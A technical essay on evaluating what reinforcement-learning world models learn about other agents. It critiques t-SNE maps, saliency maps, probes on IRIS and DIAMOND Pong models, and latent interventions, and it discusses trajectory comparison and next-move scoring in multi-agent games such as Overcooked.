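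$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a point had 30 equally likely neighbours and no others, the entropy would be $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits and the perplexity would be 30. The perplexity is therefore roughly the effective number of neighbours for each point. To reach that number, the program uses a narrow curve in a crowded region and a wide one in a sparse region.

Next, the program averages the two directions, $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$, and scales the result to get one probability $p_{ij}$ for each pair. It scatters the points at random on a flat map and gives each pair of map points $y_i$ and $y_j$ a similarity $q_{ij}$, proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$. Then it moves the map points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

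$$C = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This objective penalises separating two close neighbours on the map much more than placing two distant points side by side, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small when neighbours are separated. The method therefore prioritises keeping neighbours together over getting long distances right.

A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between points in a space with many dimensions. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat page only three can. Van der Maaten and Hinton's method, t-SNE, makes room by using a measure of similarity on the map that falls slowly with distance. Two points must be 3 units apart for their similarity to drop to a tenth of its maximum, compared with about 1.5 units under the bell curve used in an earlier version of the method. Moderately different points therefore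 end up much further apart on the map, and gaps open between groups.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, show the consequences on artificial data with a known structure. They made two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size because it adapts to local density. They then made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map reproduced this arrangement, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result.

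t-SNE can also show groups that do not exist. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map appeared to show distinct clusters. Repeated runs with identical settings sometimes produce different maps because the starting positions are random. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend comparing several maps at different perplexities, but still consider t-SNE very useful for people who know how to read it.

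### What the map of latent states adds

Ríos and colleagues published one t-SNE map and did not give its perplexity in the paper, so we cannot reliably interpret the size of the low-value group near the top or its distance from the other groups. But their main observations are about which states lie close together, which is what t-SNE preserves best. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the groups are real and that states in the same group have similar latent vectors.

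Neighbouring states in the pictures had similar values. But the critic computes the value from the latent state, and neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs. Almost any trained critic should therefore produce some agreement between position and colour, whatever the world model has learned about other agents.

In the t-SNE map, the latent states also grouped by whether the other agent was present. DreamerV2 trains the latent state to reproduce the current image, and an image with another agent in it looks different from one without. A network that only compressed single images, and never predicted anything, could therefore produce the same groups. An easy control would be to run t-SNE on the codes of such a network, or even on the raw images. If the same groups appeared, the original map would support at most the location claim, and only in the coarse sense that the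 latent state encodes whether the other agent is in view.

A shortage of apples, one of the causes Ríos and colleagues suggest, could explain the low values in the group of interactions even if the other agent had no effect. Comparing states with the same number of apples, with and without the other agent nearby, could test this.

To find evidence that the model encodes behaviour, a researcher would need to compare many moments when the current image is nearly the same but the other agent has behaved differently up to that point, say by rushing for apples in some cases and waiting in others. If the latent states differ systematically between the two histories, the model has retained something about how its partner behaves. A two-dimensional map is poorly suited to finding such a difference. A probe would be better, although it has limits of its own.

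### What pictures are good for

These pictures are still worth making. A Dreamer model comes with a decoder, so a researcher can inspect dozens of rollouts in an afternoon. Many serious failures are obvious. The other agent may vanish halfway through a rollout, split in two or walk through a wall, and apples may reappear in a patch after the last one is gone. By spotting failures like these, a researcher can refute a claim of accurate prediction much more quickly than with any statistic.

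Pictures also suggest hypotheses. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps, a related kind of picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims, from 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

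Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove this. The claim that a world model "understands" the benefit of removing rivals is hard to test for the same reason, until someone specifies what the model would predict if it did not understand.

Atrey and colleagues also tested some explanations by changing the game itself. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular explanation holds that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight did not simply follow it. The strength of the highlight depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

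In pictures from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, moving enemies looked more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues also tested this pattern and found that it was mostly absent. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies were weak and inconsistent, ranging from about −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away themselves, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

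A decoded rollout is more direct evidence than a saliency map, because it shows the model's prediction rather than how sensitive some output is to the input. But getting from the picture to an explanation takes just as much inference. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each explanation as a chain from what is salient, to what the agent has learned, to the behaviour that results. For the apple patch, this might be: "The blur lies over the apples because the model has learned that the other agent goes to apples, so if we move the apples, the blur will move with them." A researcher could test this hypothesis in an hour and might find that it is false.

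### Comparing real and imagined trajectories

One remedy for hand-picked frames is to compare a large set of imagined trajectories with a large set of real ones. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) did this in a small game with an opponent. On an 8-by-8 grid, an agent tried to collect three fuel pods and reach a goal while an adversary chased it, moving partly at random. The world model took the agent's action and both players' positions, and gave probabilities for where both would be next. A planner used the model to choose the agent's actions.

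Acharya and colleagues ran this agent in the real game and inside its own world model. They described each moment with 132 features, such as the distance between the adversary and the goal. Then they trained decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no conditions, to predict whether an episode would succeed from its starting position and what the agent would do next, such as heading for the nearest fuel pod. They trained one set of trees on real trajectories and another on imagined ones, and tested both on the same real games.

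| Prediction | Trees trained on | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Real trajectories | 86.92% | 65.86% |
| Success or failure | Imagined trajectories | 85.91% | 63.07% |
| Agent's next aim | Real trajectories | 78.36% | 43.62% |
| Agent's next aim | Imagined trajectories | 75.52% | 37.76% |

Trees trained on imagined data had nearly the same ordinary accuracy as trees trained on real data. All the trees did much worse on balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight, however rare. In predicting success or failure, even the tree trained on real games scored only 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Acharya and colleagues attribute the low scores to the trees' trouble identifying rare categories. The trees trained on imagined data also arranged their conditions in a different order from those trained on real data, which may reflect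 differences between the world model and the real game. Acharya and colleagues left the analysis of those differences to future work.

The agent can fail by being caught, so a model that predicted the adversary badly would probably have produced misleading conditions for failure. The similar scores are therefore some evidence that the model's predictions of the adversary were not badly wrong. But the trees predicted what happened to the agent, and nobody scored the adversary's predicted moves separately. The task was also easier than the apple patch, because the model received exact positions and the adversary did not learn.

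The same approach would work for the apple patch. A researcher could continue the real game and the imagined one from the same 1,000 observations, then count how often the other agent eats the last apple in each. If it does so in 2% of real continuations and 20% of imagined ones, the model misrepresents the other agent's most important habit, even if the individual frames look plausible.

### Any actions, or only the actions the agent takes

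A close match between real and imagined trajectories doesn't show whether the model can predict the results of actions outside the agent's policy, because the agent follows that policy in both. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions, while a joint model predicts the interaction that occurs when the agent follows its own policy.

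They illustrate the difference with a hidden bit. The agent has two actions: "reset" sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, the agent reads the bit through a sensor that is wrong, say, 20% of the time. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent keeps holding and reading 1, the probability rises to 0.94, then 0.985, and continues to rise with each reading. Each probability implies a slightly different forecast for the next reading, so a model that must handle any sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

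Under one fixed policy, the agent holds once after each reset. If it then reads 0, it resets, and if it reads 1, it holds once more before resetting. It never holds more than twice in a row, so the long runs that required infinitely many states never occur. Five states are enough to predict everything that happens: one for the moment before a reset, two for the possible beliefs before the first hold (0.8 and 0.2), and two for the possible beliefs before the second hold (0.94 and 0.5).

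Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to actions the agent might actually take. For any other action, it returns a failure symbol. In the example it needs six states, the same five plus one for failures. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which needs at most one more state than the joint model. A compact model that perfectly predicts an agent's normal experience may therefore give no information about what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

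A Dreamer world model takes the agent's actions as input, so it has the form of an environment model, but it learns only from actions that the agent took during training. It has no failure symbol, so it still generates images when given an unfamiliar sequence of actions, and they may look as convincing as any others. Baltieri and colleagues leave interactions between several agents to later work, but their distinction applies easily here because each apple-patch agent treats its partner as part of the environment.

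Suppose an agent fires its beam only when its partner is directly in front of it. A model that had learned "after firing, the other agent disappears" would predict every such episode correctly without having learned that aim matters. Rollouts under the agent's own policy would never reveal this mistake, but making the agent fire at empty ground while the partner stands elsewhere in view would reveal it. Similarly, if the agent never steps between its partner and an apple, its ordinary rollouts do not show how the model predicts a blocked partner will react. The response claim is about such reactions, and none of the published images test it.

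The replay buffer helps somewhat here, because it contains many actions from early in training that the final policy would never choose. But the partner was also at an early stage in those episodes, and its reactions may have changed since.

### Scoring predictions of the other agent's moves

A more direct test would record the other agent's actual moves and look up the probability the model gave each one in advance. The usual score is the average of $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is that probability. It is measured in bits per step, and lower is better.

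Return to the agent in the corridor, which moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities scores, on average,

$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} \approx 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 \approx 1.37$$

A uniform guess gives every move probability 1/3 and scores $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The gap of 0.21 bits is easy to detect, because over 200 independent steps it is about four times its standard error.

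However, a model could beat a uniform guess, scoring 1.37 bits, just by learning how often the other agent makes each move overall, regardless of the situation. Suppose the overall figures average two equally common situations. When there are apples on the left, the agent moves left 90% of the time and makes each of the other two moves 5% of the time. When there are none, it moves left 30% of the time and makes each of the other two moves 35% of the time. The averages are still 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but a model that takes the apples into account scores about 1.08 bits. A serious test of the habit claim should therefore compare the model with the overall frequencies, and ideally also with a simple rule such as "it repeats its last move".

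Dreamer does not output a probability for "left", but a researcher could estimate one by drawing 1,000 possible next latent states from a given moment, decoding each into a picture and counting where the other agent appears. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. This works only if the pictures are sharp enough to locate the agent. Deihim and colleagues do not need to sample, because their model has a module that outputs a probability for every possible action of each teammate. They train this module with the same score, in a different unit.

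### Swapping the partner

The score becomes more informative if the researcher replaces the partner without retraining the model. Put the random walker in its place, so that each move occurs a third of the time. A model that keeps predicting 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 now scores

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} + \log_2\frac{1}{0.2} + \log_2\frac{1}{0.2}\right) \approx 1.79$$

This is worse than a uniform guess, because the model is confidently applying the old partner's habit to a new one.

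| Model | Bits per step with the usual partner | Bits per step with a random walker |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Always guesses uniformly | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Infers which partner it faces | close to 1.37 | starts near 1.79, falls towards 1.58 |

A model that infers which partner it has needs time to do so. Each step with the random walker gives an average of $1.79 - 1.58 \approx 0.21$ bits of evidence that this is not the usual partner. If the model initially assigns a 1% probability to a random walker, the odds against it are 99 to 1, and about 6.6 bits of evidence are needed to make them even. That takes about 32 steps on average, which would fit within the 50-step sequences on which DreamerV2 trains.

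The score of a model that has learned a habit but cannot tell partners apart should stay at 1.79, so such a score would not show that the model had learned nothing about other agents. An apple-patch model might well behave this way, since it was trained with only one partner, which changed gradually, and that training did little to teach it to distinguish between several. A fair test of the partner-specific claim would require training the model with a varied population first.

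The score can also fall to 1.58 without any inference about the partner. The random walker will reach places where the usual partner never went, and the model, which has no data on what happens there, may spread its predictions evenly and score about 1.58. Timing helps to distinguish the two causes, because unfamiliar positions affect the prediction as soon as the walker reaches them, whereas inference depends on accumulated evidence. A cleaner control is to compare moments when the scene is the same and only the history differs. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 after 40 steps with the usual partner but 0.35 with the walker, when both stand in the same cell with the same apples in view, its prediction depends on how the partner has behaved.

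## Reading the opponent's position from a world model of Pong

Ríos and colleagues looked for the other agent in pictures and on a map. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, instead used probes on world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The probes' targets included the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong.

In Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the other misses. The learning agent controls the right paddle, and the game's own program controls the left one. Breakout has no opponent, which makes it a useful comparison.

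The two models Zhang probed, IRIS and DIAMOND, work very differently. IRIS compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into 16 tokens in a 4-by-4 grid, each with one of 512 possible values. A ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens of the next image. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it to produce the next frame. Its network shrinks the image in four encoder stages to a narrow bottleneck, then enlarges it in four decoder stages. Skip connections carry detail directly from the encoder to the decoder.

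### How the probes work

Zhang recorded each model's internal states on 10,000 frames per game, at every layer, with the weights frozen. The true positions came from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) had already identified which bytes hold the locations of the ball, the paddles and other objects in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*.

For each layer and each fact, Zhang fitted a ridge regression. If $h_i$ is the internal state on frame $i$ and $y_i$ is the true position, the regression chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

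$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second, for which Zhang set $\lambda = 1$, discourages large weights. Zhang also trained a small neural network to recover the same facts, since it can find relationships that a linear regression misses. Zhang evaluated both kinds of probe with five-fold cross-validation, training them on four fifths of the frames, testing them on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every frame had been in the test set once.

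The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true positions that the probe's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average position $\bar{y}$, and negative for a probe that does worse than that. The player's paddle in Pong is 16 pixels tall and its position varies over 156 pixels (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*). If the paddle spent equal time at every height, the standard deviation of its position would be about 45 pixels. An $R^2$ of 0.97 would then mean a typical error of $45 \times \sqrt{0.03} \approx 8$ pixels, half the height of the paddle, and an $R^2$ of 0.995 would mean about 3 pixels.

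### Scores in Pong and Breakout

In Pong, the linear probe recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. The neural network reached 0.995 and 0.99. Zhang plots the opponent's paddle as a curve across the layers of each model but gives no number for it in the text, and the table of results covers only Breakout:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Player's paddle | Score |
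|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

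The first three rows are controls. The untrained model shows how much a probe can recover before the world model has learned anything. Shuffled labels pair each frame with the opponent's position from another frame, so the labels have no real relationship to the frames. Raw pixels show how much a probe can recover from the image itself.

The raw pixels already give a score of 0.9989 for the player's paddle, which left almost no room for the world models to improve on it. The opponent's paddle is also a visible bar that moves along a fixed line, so a near-perfect score for it would be no more surprising.

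The ball is different. Probes for its horizontal position score −1.31 on the raw pixels and above 0.8 on both trained models. Zhang concludes that the models extract nontrivial structure. This seems right, but the negative score doesn't mean that the ball is missing from the pixels. With at least 4,096 values per image and 8,000 frames for training in cross-validation, the regression can easily overfit. The probes trained on shuffled labels also suggest overfitting, since they score about −0.5 when a probe with nothing to learn should score about 0.

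In Breakout, IRIS's tokeniser, which compresses single images, gives an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The transformer, which makes the predictions, raises this only to 0.85. Zhang found the same flat profile for IRIS in Pong. Most of what these probes recover is therefore available before the model has predicted anything. In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score peaks at the bottleneck. At one decoder stage it falls to −0.27 while a neural network probe still scores 0.91, so a failed linear probe may only mean that the information is encoded nonlinearly.

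### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study language models have long worried that a probe may learn a task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

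Others accepted the need for a baseline but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation, because it gives "love" only one label when the English word can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels with the help of the representation, which penalises complicated probes.

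Zhang reports a "selectivity gap", which is the neural network's $R^2$ minus the linear probe's. This measures how far the encoding departs from a linear one, so a small gap does not rule out memorisation.

Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out leakage between the training and test sets either. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so if a rally contributes frames to both sets, a probe can do well by matching test frames to near-copies in the training set. Once the labels are shuffled, neighbouring frames no longer have similar labels, so this matching stops helping. Zhang does not report whether the five folds kept whole games together.

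A control in the style of Hewitt and Liang would give every frame of a rally the same random number. If a probe could predict that number on held-out frames, it would be recognising rallies. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, assigning one fixed random label to all internal states at the same position in a chain of reasoning.

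### Why the paddle's position supports only a location claim

Even a perfect score for predicting the opponent's paddle position would show only that the model represents where the paddle is now, which is visible on screen. In Overcooked, researchers have probed for a partner's skill, which can't be seen in any single frame.

The score may not even establish that much, because the opponent is a simple script. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) says that the paddle goes up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996.

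A probe could therefore predict the paddle's height from the ball's. The ball's exact height would predict the paddle's with an $R^2$ of $0.996^2 \approx 0.992$. If the linear probe recovers the ball's height with an $R^2$ of 0.97, and its errors are unrelated to how far the paddle lags behind, it could predict the paddle's height with an $R^2$ of about $0.97 \times 0.992 \approx 0.96$, even if the latent state contained no separate information about the paddle. A skilled player hits steeper shots than a random one, so the correlation in Zhang's frames may be lower. A better test would use only frames where the ball and paddle are at very different heights, such as those just after a steep rebound.

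The opponent's paddle can also indicate where the ball is. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on Pong relied on the opponent's paddle to place their own, perhaps because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle does not. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. These agents were model-free, but tracking the paddle could help a world model in a similar way. Even if a world model relies heavily on the paddle's position, it may be using it to locate the ball.

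### A probe that would test behaviour

To test whether the world model encodes the opponent's habits, a probe needs a target that isn't on the screen yet, such as the height of the opponent's paddle ten frames later. The present positions of the paddle and the ball already predict much of this, so the probe must beat a regression that receives those positions and the ball's velocity. If the regression lacked the velocity, the probe could outperform it just because the latent state encodes the ball's motion, even if that state contains nothing about the opponent.

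Suppose the opponent's paddle follows the ball at up to 2 pixels per frame. Over ten frames, the paddle doesn't move if the ball stays level with it, and it rises 20 pixels if the ball stays either 20 or 60 pixels above its starting position. No linear regression on the ball and paddle positions predicts all three outcomes correctly. If a linear probe reads the correct later position from the latent state in all three cases, the network has already done part of the computation needed to predict the opponent.

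This test would show very little if the probe were a neural network, because the probe could learn the opponent's rule from the labels by itself. Changing the opponent is one way around this problem. Blüml and colleagues built a version of Pong in which the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the player hits it back. *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the Atari games, includes this lazy opponent and another that moves at random. A researcher could train one world model on ordinary Pong and another on lazy Pong, show both the same frames, and train the same kind of probe on each model's latent state to predict the opponent's later position. Both latent states should contain the present positions, so if the first model's probe predicted better on ordinary games and the second's on lazy ones, the most likely reason would be that each model had learned the behaviour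 of the opponent in its training games.

Another option is to train the probe only on present positions and then apply it to imagined states. The probe gets no future labels, so it can't learn the opponent's rule, and any correct forecast must come from the world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used this method on CartPole, where an agent swings up a pole on a cart and balances it. They trained three types of world model on images and used frozen probes to read the predicted pole angle from rollouts. The predictions of all three departed from the real trajectory within 30 steps.

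Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show why a probe of the present state can miss such failures. They used the true state of CartPole as the latent state and added noise to the true dynamics. The reward fell, but the probes' $R^2$ stayed at 1 because every state was still perfectly readable. Other agents' habits are part of the learned dynamics, as the derivation of $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$ showed, so a model could represent the opponent's position perfectly and still be wrong about where the opponent will go.

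In their trained models, facts that require more than one frame were also harder to recover. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the error with shuffled labels, and velocity errors between 3 and 22%. When they reduced the input of two models from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130%. A habit usually takes longer to observe than a velocity, so good scores for positions are weak evidence that a model has learned habits.

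*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* reports an experiment with five trained world models, including DIAMOND but not IRIS. The researchers froze each model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and tested the policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The agent originally trained with DIAMOND averaged 19.7, but the new policy averaged −9.6. In one of DIAMOND's rollouts, the player's own paddle disappeared. Zhang probed a different copy of DIAMOND, so the comparison is indirect, but a model from which the ball can be read doesn't necessarily simulate the game reliably.

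### Shifting the latent state along the probe's direction

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. To look for use, Zhang intervened on the hidden state $h$ in layer 5 of IRIS. The weights of a linear probe point in the direction in which its predicted position increases fastest. Zhang scaled this direction to length 1, called it $\hat{w}$, and pushed the state along it by an amount $\alpha$:

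$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{w}$$

Zhang measured how much IRIS's probabilities for the next tokens changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Zhang reports this intervention for Breakout only. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change at 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the player's paddle, and Zhang concludes that the representations are "functionally used".

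These correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. The divergence is 0 when $\alpha = 0$ and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is 0. For small shifts in a smooth network it therefore grows roughly as $c\alpha^2$, where $c$ depends on the direction. If $\alpha$ takes evenly spaced values from 0 upwards, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{15}}{4} \approx 0.97$$

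The correlations show that IRIS's predictions are at least somewhat sensitive to the probe's directions, but not that these directions matter more than others. Almost any direction that affects the output at all, including one chosen at random, would produce a correlation of this size, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

The informative quantity is $c$, or simply the size of the change at a given shift. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball, which is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time. For the player's paddle it was 0.033, about 16 times as large, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But a shift of 40 changes the probe's reading by 40 times the length of its original weight vector, and this length can differ between the paddle and the ball, so the paddle may have moved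 further.

The divergence also does not show what changed. If the direction encodes the ball's position, pushing the state along it should make the ball appear further to the right in the next image and leave everything else in place. A researcher could check this by decoding the predicted tokens, and could also push the state in 100 random directions to see how often the ball moves as far.

The same method could test whether a world model of Pong has learned that the opponent follows the ball. A researcher could shift the ball upwards in the latent state, leave the opponent's paddle where it is, and continue the rollout. If the model has learned this habit, the imagined paddle should rise over the next few frames. The researcher would first have to separate the latent directions for the ball and the paddle. The two nearly always move together in the frames used to train the probe, so an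 edit along the probe's direction for the ball may also shift the paddle.

In another intervention on both games, Zhang replaced single image tokens and measured the disruption to IRIS's predictions. In Breakout, replacing the token covering the area of the score and the bricks disrupted predictions most. The correlation between disruption and distance from the ball was about 0.56 in Breakout and only about 0.13 in Pong. Zhang gives no separate result for the tokens that cover the opponent's paddle.

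### Readable information that a planner cannot use

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found a large gap between the information that can be read from a latent state and the information that is useful for planning. They used PushT, a simulated task where an agent pushes a block to a target position. Their planner simulates many action sequences and ranks them by how close the final latent state is to that of the goal image. They trained several versions of the same world model, some with extra objectives such as predicting which action led from one latent state to the next, or which action a demonstrator took on the way to the goal.

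| Version | State $R^2$ | Action $R^2$ | Goal-action $R^2$ | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With action objective | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| With action, goal-action, reward and value objectives | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| With action and goal-action objectives | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.412 | 92.7% |

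The probes' scores differ by at most about 0.03, while success ranges from 49% to 93%. Rank agreement measures how well the ranking of random plans by distance in latent space matches their ranking by real outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

Suppose the latent state stores the block's distance from its target divided by ten, and the arm's distance unscaled. One plan puts the block exactly on target but leaves the arm 5 cm away, so its latent distance is 5. Another leaves the block 20 cm off target and the arm 2 cm away, so its latent distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$. The planner picks the second plan, although it leaves the block in the wrong place. A linear probe would still recover the block's position perfectly, by multiplying by ten.

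Rank agreement explains only part of the difference in success, because it is almost the same in the last three versions, whose success rates range from 64% to 93%. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once, for a single pass through the data. With ten passes, their best version reached 98.7%, compared with a published result of 96% for the base model, so the large gap was measured early in training.

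Probes did detect one failure. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that keeps latent states from collapsing together, the state $R^2$ fell to −6.14 and success to 2%. A poor score can thus reveal a broken representation, but finding the opponent's paddle in a Pong model with a probe does not show whether the agent's decisions would change if the paddle were somewhere else.

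## Predicting a partner's next move in Overcooked

The Pong probes recovered where the opponent's paddle was, but not where it would go next. A model trained to predict the next state also forecasts the other agent's move, so researchers can compare that forecast with what the other agent does. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with both AI partners and people. Its training method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), includes next-state prediction because of an argument in an earlier paper on learning from experts that an agent can only predict the next state well if it predicts what the others will do.

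### Learning from experts by predicting the next state

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studies whether an agent can learn by watching more skilled agents that have no reason to teach it. The game, Goal Cycle, is played on a 13-by-13 grid with obstacles and three identical-looking goal tiles. An agent earns 1 for the first goal it reaches and 1 for each later goal it visits in the correct order, but loses 1.5 for visiting a wrong one. It must work out the order again in every episode. Two expert agents usually share the grid with the novice. Each agent turns from red to blue as it collects rewards, so the novice can see which agents are doing well.

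After the first goal, an agent that picks one of the other two at random has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$, so early in training it does better by stopping. A more far-sighted agent would take the risk, because three goals allow only two orders and a single guess reveals the right one for the rest of the episode.

Watching an expert reveals the order for free, but Ndousse and colleagues argue that a model-free agent will struggle to learn from it. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient learning, the size of each update is proportional to the reward that followed. If the novice earns nothing in an episode, it learns nothing from that episode, even if an expert solved the task in front of it. They therefore added layers that predict the next image, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, from the novice's latent state and its own action. Training then reduced the average prediction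 error as well as increasing the reward:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \right|$$

An expert's move now affects the novice's training whether or not the novice earns a reward. The novice never receives the experts' actions or labels showing which parts of the image are agents, so the experts' policies are part of the dynamics it learns, as $\pi$ was in the earlier derivation. Ndousse and colleagues reason that the network "must correctly predict other agents' actions in order to accurately predict the next state".

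They compared four kinds of novice, one of which had to reproduce the current image instead of predicting the next one.

| Training | Result in Goal Cycle |
|---|---|
| Alone, predicting the next image | Every run stopped after one goal |
| With experts, no extra objective | Every run stopped after one goal |
| With experts, reproducing the current image | Better than either of the above |
| With experts, predicting the next image | Best, with most runs outscoring the experts |

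The successful novices waited while an expert tried the goals and incurred the penalties, then followed it. They also followed new experts in unfamiliar environments, including a maze, and outperformed the baselines there even when the grid also contained two agents that moved at random. The agents' colours may have helped the novices choose whom to follow, since an agent that rarely earns a reward stays red.

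Training the agent to reconstruct the current image also helped, even though this doesn't require predicting what anyone will do next. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from representing the experts, even without predicting their moves. Prediction helped more, which fits the argument about modelling other agents, but individual runs tended either to reach expert level or to fail completely, so averages over five runs are an unreliable way to compare the two objectives. Ndousse and colleagues also did not score predictions of the experts' movements separately from the rest of the image.

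### Two cooks in one kitchen

Overcooked is a simplified version of the video game of the same name. Two players move around a small grid kitchen, put ingredients into pots, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) lists six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or uses whatever the player is facing. In the version in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a pot starts cooking when it contains three onions and takes 20 time steps. If both players try to enter the same cell, neither moves.

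Most studies use five standard kitchens. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the coordination needed in two of them. In Coordination Ring, the cooks must avoid blocking each other as they travel between two corners. In Counter Circuit, they can save time by passing onions across the middle counter, which requires close cooperation.

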